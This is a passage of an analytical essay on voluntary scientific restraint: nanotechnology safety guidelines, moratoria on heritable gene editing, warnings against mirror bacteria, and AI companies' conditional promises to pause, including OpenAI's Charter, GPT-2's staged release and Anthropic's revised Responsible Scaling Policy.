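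This position was consistent with Drexler's fears, since he believed that only research could produce the shields. It was also convenient, because the people who said that safety required vigorous research were the people who wanted to do it, and they weren't offering to give up anything. Their warnings are good evidence that they were worried, but not that they would have made sacrifices for safety.

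### The Foresight guidelines

In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar, where at least a dozen people, including Drexler and Merkle, drafted safety guidelines.

The version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 flatly prohibited only one type of design: artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other design rules were ways to achieve this. A device could depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would soon stop working if it escaped. Designers could also give it an expiry date. If a replicator carried its own blueprint, the blueprint was to be encrypted so that any copying error would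 scramble all of it, which would prevent the replicator from evolving. Replicators were also to leave an audit trail. The guidelines discouraged evolution and unsealed experiments with mutation, but did not forbid them.

The vitamin rule resembles the use of weakened bacteria, which biologists began designing at Asilomar. The drafters cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as a precedent and were impressed that private companies had voluntarily submitted plans for review. But the Foresight Institute, unlike the NIH, had no grants to withhold from anyone who broke its rules.

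The guidelines were voluntary and meant for researchers, companies, governments and funders. Suggested incentives included cheaper insurance for firms that complied and access to the most advanced tools only for developers who had agreed to the rules. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the head of Zyvex, a company that hoped to build an assembler, wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the guidelines. Two of his senior scientists had helped write them.

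Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) later turned the rules into scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, although the machines in question could not yet be built. He hoped that future versions would be specific enough to form the basis of law.

### Bill Joy's call to give it up

In April 2000, while the drafters were still debating whether to publish widely, *Wired* printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued for relinquishment. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) summarises his view as being that avoiding grey goo means not developing any such technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis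 Fukuyama later called for a moratorium too. Joy was a technologist, but his career was in computing, so he had much less to lose than Drexler from giving up nanotechnology.

Drexler's circle replied that a ban would have to be perfect. The guidelines argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Jacobstein added that the raw material would be carbon, which is available everywhere, and that limits on research in open countries might not slow it elsewhere, for example in China. He also wrote that nanotechnology might relieve poverty and disease, and that this hope "should not be relinquished lightly, particularly by those least affected".

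The point about who bears the burden of relinquishment is strong. The 99.99% argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone prepared to evade a ban would also ignore voluntary guidelines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another enthusiast, conceded something similar in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*. He wrote that safe designs could prevent accidents but would not remove the threat of grey goo, so people would need a nanotechnological immune system before anyone could release the goo.

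The disagreement is therefore about whether open research would produce a defence before a weapon. Drexler's admission that replicators would be easier to build than shields supports Joy's position. But if research stopped everywhere except in one secret laboratory, nobody would have a shield when that laboratory succeeded. Which danger is greater depends on how many groups could do the work in secret, and nobody could estimate that for a technology that did not exist.

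The two sides were on better terms than their positions suggest. The Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss the guidelines in May 2000, although he thought people should give up nanotechnology rather than develop it. He proposed that developers should have to carry insurance, and Jacobstein included the suggestion in the next draft.

### The test that never came

Rules like these are tested when somebody can gain by breaking them. Nobody could gain that way without a working assembler, or at least one that seemed close, and many chemists thought assemblers were impossible.

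The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Engines of Creation* had fascinated him in 1991, and he said it had started his own work in nanotechnology. But in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and that atoms would stick to them.

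*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler said that his assemblers had no fingers of the kind Smalley had described. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and the bonds inside each molecule would hold its other atoms in place. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley countered that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was likely to be "very, very short".

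Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* points out that chemists had reported enzymes working in organic solvents in 1984, and that some work with no liquid at all. But this did not show that anyone could build an assembler. Drexler's side had calculations and the example of living cells, while Smalley wanted a convincing list of reactions that would work. In 1996 the Foresight Institute had offered $250,000 for the first working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, and twenty years later nobody had claimed the prize.

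The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. According to Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history*, the initiative defined its subject as anything between 1 and 100 nanometres in size with novel properties, which included new semiconductors, several branches of chemistry and advanced materials. The Foresight Institute complained that none of the billions in government funding went directly to molecular manufacturing. The institute had an interest in saying so, but its complaint is consistent with the initiative's broad definition.

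Drexler then withdrew the scenario that had made him famous. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They said a desktop factory with tiny parts bolted in place would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building something like a runaway replicator. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", though he did not say it was physically impossible. He now thought the main danger was that people would deliberately misuse such factories, for example to make weapons.

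He also wrote that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. If so, the change spread slowly even within his own circle, because Merkle was still defending self-replicating assemblers as the most likely route in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). Drexler regretted not having described the desktop factory sooner.

His change of mind made the guidelines' central rule even easier to follow. At first, developers were promising not to build a wild replicator when they could not build any replicator. After 2004, they would have had little commercial reason to build one even if they could. That is good for safety, since people are more likely to keep a rule when they give up nothing by following it, but it reveals very little about whether developers would have held back from something valuable. The insulin researchers at UCSF,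 who did have something valuable within reach, broke their rules.

The case is also awkward for Drexler's claim that competition makes stopping virtually impossible. If he was right that assemblers are feasible, a funding decision and the indifference of chemists were enough to hold back a technology of enormous military value for decades, without a treaty or inspectors. If Smalley was right that they aren't feasible, there was no such technology to hold back. We can't tell from this history which of them was right, so it gives little support to either Drexler's strategy or Joy's.

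### Whether the warnings cost the field support

Several people close to the events believed that talk of grey goo had done damage. Baum reported that Smalley, besides his scientific objections, thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley had asked schoolchildren near Houston to write about the subject, and nearly half of the thirty best essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Most of the writers were deeply worried. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

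Drexler agreed about the damage but blamed it on how scientists had reacted to the grey goo scenario. He wrote that scientists who wanted to distance their own work from grey goo had denied that molecular manufacturing was possible, and that this had hindered research. In a history of its own work, the Foresight Institute describes the scenario as a major obstacle to getting scientists to take his proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. Jacobstein admitted that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation had made it harder to win acceptance for the guidelines.

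These accounts deserve some weight, especially Jacobstein's, because he was admitting a drawback of his own project. But most of them come from people who had lost an argument about funding, and it is more comfortable to believe that funders feared the publicity than that they thought the chemistry was wrong. None of the accounts identifies a grant that a funder refused because of grey goo.

There is also evidence for the less comfortable explanation in the *MIT Technology Review* profile, which appeared a year before Joy's essay. By then, mainstream researchers were already ignoring Drexler. Those quoted doubted that his mechanical assemblers would work, and some disliked his association with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Drexler joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one. The warnings, in print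 since 1986, may also have put researchers off, but the profile shows they had other reasons to ignore him.

Bold claims about nanotechnology may have attracted money to the field. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, argued that without Drexler's vision, nobody would have heard of nanotechnology and the government would not have been investing billions in it. That vision included both the promises and the dangers, so their effects are difficult to separate.

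The warnings probably lost molecular manufacturing some goodwill, mainly by giving other scientists a reason to distance themselves from it. There is no good evidence that they harmed nanoscale science as a whole, since its federal funding went ahead. If anyone suffered for the warnings, it was the people who gave them, which might discourage scientists in a similar position from speaking up. By 2015, "nanotechnology", the word Drexler had made famous, often referred to "substantially unrelated areas of materials science", according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015).

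## Heritable gene editing and mirror bacteria

Nobody could test the nanotechnology guidelines because nobody could build the machines they covered. Biologists have since tried restraint with gene-edited babies, when they were close to possible, and with mirror bacteria, which are probably at least a decade away.

### What scientists agreed in 2015

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool from 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the cell's repair machinery can rewrite the sequence. Doctors already use it on somatic cells, which don't pass DNA to children. But an edit to an embryo can reach every cell in the body, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

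The signers of the March 2015 appeal in *Science* included people who had built the field, such as Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and Berg and Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, signed too, but said the discussion "strikes me as a bit exaggerated", according to Reason's *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium*. He thought any technology not yet proved safe was already under a moratorium in practice. The article itself objected that involving bioethicists would delay benefits to patients. It noted that experts had once wanted to ban in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had since produced some four million children.

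In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The organising committee, which again included Berg and Baltimore, wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it "would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved safety and effectiveness issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee wanted laboratory research to continue, even on human embryos, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

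This protected useful research, but it also let laboratories learn every step except the last. The committee did not say who would decide whether society had reached a consensus, and it set no date for a decision, though it wanted people to revisit the question regularly.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Mullin (2025), in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, writes that He Jiankui edited three embryos and used them to start pregnancies. Other scientists objected that the technology was too new and that the change was an enhancement because it did not treat any disease the children had.

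In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China also changed its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by Hank Greely. He Jiankui has since left prison and continues to research gene editing without government support.

In 2019 several leading scientists called for a global moratorium on editing the human germline in *Nature*. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an international agreement not to approve pregnancies from edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met". Francis Collins, then NIH director, strongly backed it. The proposal would have committed countries, whereas the 2015 committee had mainly addressed scientists.

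Baltimore was among those who objected, because he thought a moratorium would set rules that would be hard to change. The recombinant DNA guidelines were loosened slowly, which gives his worry some support, but a review date like the 1974 moratorium's might have addressed it. Another objection is that someone who had ignored the 2015 statement would probably have ignored a second one. That is a reason for enforceable national laws, which are closer to what the 2019 group proposed.

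#### Whether one defection means failure

If the 2015 request aimed to prevent every such birth, it failed. But He Jiankui's case is still the only one publicly known, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, though there may be others that nobody has announced. One known case in more than a decade is a good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. The harm from one case is limited to the children and their descendants, so a rule that prevents most attempts is still worth having.

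It is harder to say how much of this record comes from voluntary restraint, because few people had a strong reason to go ahead. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF to choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would matter most to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders which found that such couples probably have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease. These numbers also weaken Reason's comparison with IVF, which helped far more people.

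The method also has a serious technical problem. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so the tested cells may look fine while others carry a dangerous mistake. For about a decade, Congress has also included a provision in its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. A scientist who held back may have been keeping the 2015 promise, or may have had few patients, an unreliable method and no legal way to proceed.

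### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Several companies announced or explored plans to edit embryos in 2025. Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her company, then named Manhattan Project, aimed to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and follow US rules. By September, Origin Genomics was testing its technology in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

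Preventive, another company, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington is a former student of Doudna's, and its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive has considered running experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid disease. This once made restraint easy, but it now gives investors a reason to look for a larger market and leads some enthusiasts to favor enhancement. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was "not really any benefit" in starting with disease, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. He thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Experts doubt that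 editing a few genes would do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing, but a company needs only customers who believe it would work.

In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November in response to the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Their members want gene editing to succeed, but mostly in somatic cells, so a ban on edited babies would barely affect their work. It might even protect them, since a scandal over a child harmed by editing could turn the public against their treatments.

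There are still good technical reasons for their caution. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from ready, and she thought some people in these companies were naive about what could go wrong. A year later, researchers reported that base editing, a newer method that avoids cutting both strands of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos but introduced others.

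Patents also restrain heritable gene editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR methods, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in people. This binds companies that want a licence, but may not stop a clinic in a country where nobody enforces the patents.

### Mirror-image life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make mirror versions of some of these molecules. The body's enzymes do not fit mirror molecules well and so break them down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs.

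A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to change at once. But scientists might eventually build one.

The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many of its sensors might not detect a mirror bacterium. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread widely in the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

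#### How the enthusiasts changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He also recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. The foundation then made two grants totalling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

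The doubts began with Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist outside the project who was studying biological risks with funding from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his fears about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could reassure Esvelt. A larger group then tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

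One member, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had shared in the 2019 funding and said she was embarrassed not to have been the first to raise the risks. Glass, who had spent much of the past 20 years on synthetic cells, said he began "feeling ill" as he went through the arguments in early 2024.

The warning appeared in *Science* that December with 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. Most of them had at first doubted the danger. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay had been among the front-runners in the effort to create mirror life. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe, and that funders should not support attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

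#### Why they did not ask for a delay

Adamala and colleagues rejected the Asilomar solution of using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, because a weakened mirror bacterium might escape its safeguards through evolution or human error, and somebody could deliberately engineer the safeguards away. They also thought no drug or other countermeasure could protect whole ecosystems. If they are right, waiting a few years would do little to reduce the danger.

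The possible loss is also much larger than the benefit of the technology. Suppose mirror bacteria would be worth B if all went well and would cause a loss of L if they escaped, and p is the chance of an escape. Building them has a positive expected value only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

If the potential loss from mirror bacteria is a million times the benefit, even a risk of about one in a million is too high. Nobody has measured either quantity, but the group considered the benefit small because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

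For the same reason, the researchers gave up less than their dramatic warning might suggest. Adamala and Kay lost a long-term ambition, along with the funding and prestige that might have followed. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. Unlike Mertz, they had not yet made anything they needed to destroy. Still, they went further than Drexler's circle by publicly turning against a project they had won money for.

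### After the warning

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories of the *Science* article wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The organisers planned further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

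According to Ireland's *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (2026), there were still no known projects to build a mirror bacterium as of July 2026. But the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned in March that progress on mirror molecules could make building one cheaper and accessible to more people. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working with China in particular, on the grounds that secrecy is impractical and that excluding rivals could start a race everyone should avoid.

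So far, the restraint depends mainly on scientists' promises and funders' decisions. A private backer who disagreed could still pay for the work, and the two signatories acknowledged that self-restraint would not be enough without lasting policy.

#### The case against the alarm

Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is too remote to worry about. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, put it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. One expert Cara (2026) interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* said he took it "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. This does little to answer people who agree that such an organism is at least a decade away but want to settle the rules before then.

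A better objection is that the immune system might detect mirror bacteria more easily than the warning suggests. Carbohydrates called glycans already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing organisms, and the immune system can recognise both. Experiments with isolated mirror molecules could help settle this without anyone building a living organism, which is a good reason not to restrict mirror chemistry too broadly.

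The hardest disagreement is about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop before making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks those steps would be far from straightforward. He wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs, and he insists on distinguishing "mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life". A ban on mirror ribosomes would deny researchers in his field something they want now. Whether it would be worth that loss depends on how difficult the remaining steps are, which nobody will know for certain until someone has tried more of them.

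### Restraint near and far from a capability

| | Heritable gene editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first major appeal to the capability | Under four years | Perhaps 10 to 30 years |
| Who could do it now | Many laboratories with access to a fertility clinic | Nobody |
| Commercial demand | Few patients, but growing interest in enhancement | Little for the organism, more for mirror molecules |
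| Harm from one defection | Mostly to the children and their descendants | Possibly worldwide and irreversible |
| Publicly known defections | One | None |

The last row makes restraint on mirror bacteria look stronger than restraint on gene editing, but nobody has yet been able to make mirror bacteria. The gene-editing record, which includes one defection, is better evidence of how scientists behave when they can do what they have promised not to do. Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so almost any determined group with the right skills could try.

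Acting early still has a practical advantage. Medical ethicists describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to control but hard to understand, and by the time people understand it, it may be too widespread to control. Mirror-life researchers chose to act while they were uncertain, when stopping required few people to give up anything they already had. They could also try to block components that someone would need years later to build a mirror bacterium. The 2015 committee had no similar option because laboratories and clinics already routinely used the components of embryo editing.

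Early restraint needs to be more reliable for mirror bacteria than for heritable gene editing, because a single failure could cause a catastrophe. It also has to last for decades, while the science gets easier and the people who promised it retire. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines how it might end, with a drug company announcing that it will build mirror life and keep it safely contained, "and trust us". If a mirror organism became the cheapest way to make a profitable drug, that company would have a motive that no laboratory has today.

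## AI labs' advance promises to stop or slow

Unlike the mirror-life researchers, who gave up something nobody could yet build, AI companies were already building the technology that worried them and wanted to continue. Some therefore made a *conditional commitment*, a promise to stop or slow down if a stated condition occurs, and kept working in the meantime.

A lab's promise to stop or slow under a stated condition can strongly appeal to enthusiasts. The benefits keep coming for as long as the work seems safe, and the company decides what it will do before a valuable product is at stake. But a company gives up nothing when it makes the promise. Its commitment is tested only if the condition occurs, which will probably be when the technology is most valuable and rivals are close behind.

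Suppose stopping would cost a company C, and breaking its promise would cost it R in lost trust, among its own staff as well as the public. A company that considers only its own interest will choose the cheaper option when the time comes. If q is the chance that the condition occurs, the expected cost of making the promise is

q × min(C, R).

To take invented numbers, if the condition for stopping or slowing has a 10% chance of occurring, keeping the promise would cost $10 billion and breaking it would cost $1 billion, then a company that would break the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. A company certain to keep its word has an expected cost of $1 billion, yet outsiders would hear the same announcement from both. A company can also withdraw the promise before the condition occurs. That usually looks better than breaking it afterwards, so companies are most likely to withdraw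 a costly promise when the condition seems near.

The people who run AI companies care about other things too, so this is only a baseline for judging what they did.

### Asilomar again, and OpenAI's Charter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held an AI conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The conference produced 23 principles, including that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and that AI that improves itself should be under strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk all signed them. But the principles didn't specify when developers would have to act or require any particular action, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

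OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, was more definite. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

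This is an extraordinary offer from an enthusiast, since OpenAI would be giving up the prize it was founded to win. The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and safe enough and had the right values, and would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". By 2026 a competitor could plausibly meet the two-year forecast, but OpenAI would still have to certify that competitor as trustworthy while competing with it for customers. The clause also would not apply if the leading project was reckless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

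In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out what guides the company now, but did not include the promise to assist a rival (Altman, 2026). He wrote instead that he expected periods when the company would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is a forecast, and he did not specify what would trigger such cooperation or mention ceasing to compete. He also promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but did not explain why the promise to assist a rival was missing. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it has not formally withdrawn the clause, but it does not appear to have ever used it.

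### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI's first real act of restraint was to withhold a finished model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement Dario Amodei co-wrote before he left to found Anthropic, listed misleading news, impersonation and spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

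OpenAI then released the model in four steps. The first version had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), about 8% as many as the full model. Versions with 345 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between steps, outside partners tested the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University found that people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

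*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that five other groups had replicated the full GPT-2 model by August. Other developers released larger models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping its word under competition, though it gave up little by doing so because GPT-2 was not a product.

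In his 2026 essay, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing each new level of capability so that society can adapt to it. A worry that was first a reason to hold a model back thus became a reason to release models. Either approach can be sensible, but a company that follows iterative deployment can usually say that its next release is part of its safety strategy.

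### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

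No major lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. He also thought the letter lacked technical detail.

The letter asked other people to pause, so it did not test whether most of its signers would slow their own work. Musk is the exception. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced xAI publicly in July, and it released its first chatbot in November. This did not break the letter's terms, because the new company had no system more powerful than GPT-4 to stop training. But a pause would have kept OpenAI from training more powerful systems while xAI caught up. Musk had warned about AI for years and may well have meant what he signed, but he was not offering to slow down himself. Bengio, who ran no competing company, had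 no such advantage to gain. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, gave xAI a failing grade for safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended. Under the policy, a company would instead keep training and stop only if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

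Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards that Anthropic would need once a model passed a certain capability threshold. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

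Anthropic gave detailed definitions of levels 2 and 3, where its promise was easiest to keep, but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

The policy passed its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards for its relevant models, including filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could not prove that the models had crossed the threshold, but acted as a precaution. It said the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

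#### The February 2026 version

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". It also requires a report every three to six months on the risks from Anthropic's models, which outside experts will review in some circumstances.

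Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is more realistic than the old one, since a leader can wait for a while without losing first place. By that autumn, even critics such as Karpf were describing Anthropic as winning, so the first condition was arguably met. The second depends entirely on how the company's leaders judge the risk.

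Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected thresholds to be clear moments that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

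The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

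One executive put it more bluntly in a Time interview quoted by Semafor, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, knowing that he will later beg to be untied.

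#### How good the reasons were

Ambiguous tests are a real problem, but they do not explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause. It had already shown in 2025 that it could act on an uncertain result by applying the safeguards anyway. The ambiguity instead hurt its hope of persuading everyone else.

The difficulty of the higher levels is a stranger reason, because the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to stopping if it could not provide the safeguards. Anthropic now expected that it might be unable to provide them, and removed the requirement first. The company said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". This is more honest than waiting to break the promise, but it is also what we would expect, from the arithmetic at the start, of a company looking after its own interest.

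Anthropic's strongest argument is that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals, but it had competitors in 2023 too. It says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time AI reached the thresholds. The original promise therefore also depended on others cooperating, a condition that people who relied on the promise could easily have missed.

Officials loosened the recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in that the organisms were less dangerous than biologists had feared, whereas Anthropic loosened its policy while saying that it could no longer make a strong case that its models were low-risk.

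According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. The charge of a veneer is hard to reconcile with the level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic built and used. The claim that Anthropic broke its commitments depends on whether a company may revise a promise it always described as a living document. Anthropic was entitled to revise the policy, but the promised pause had given outsiders a reason to trust the company, and the revision took that reason away.

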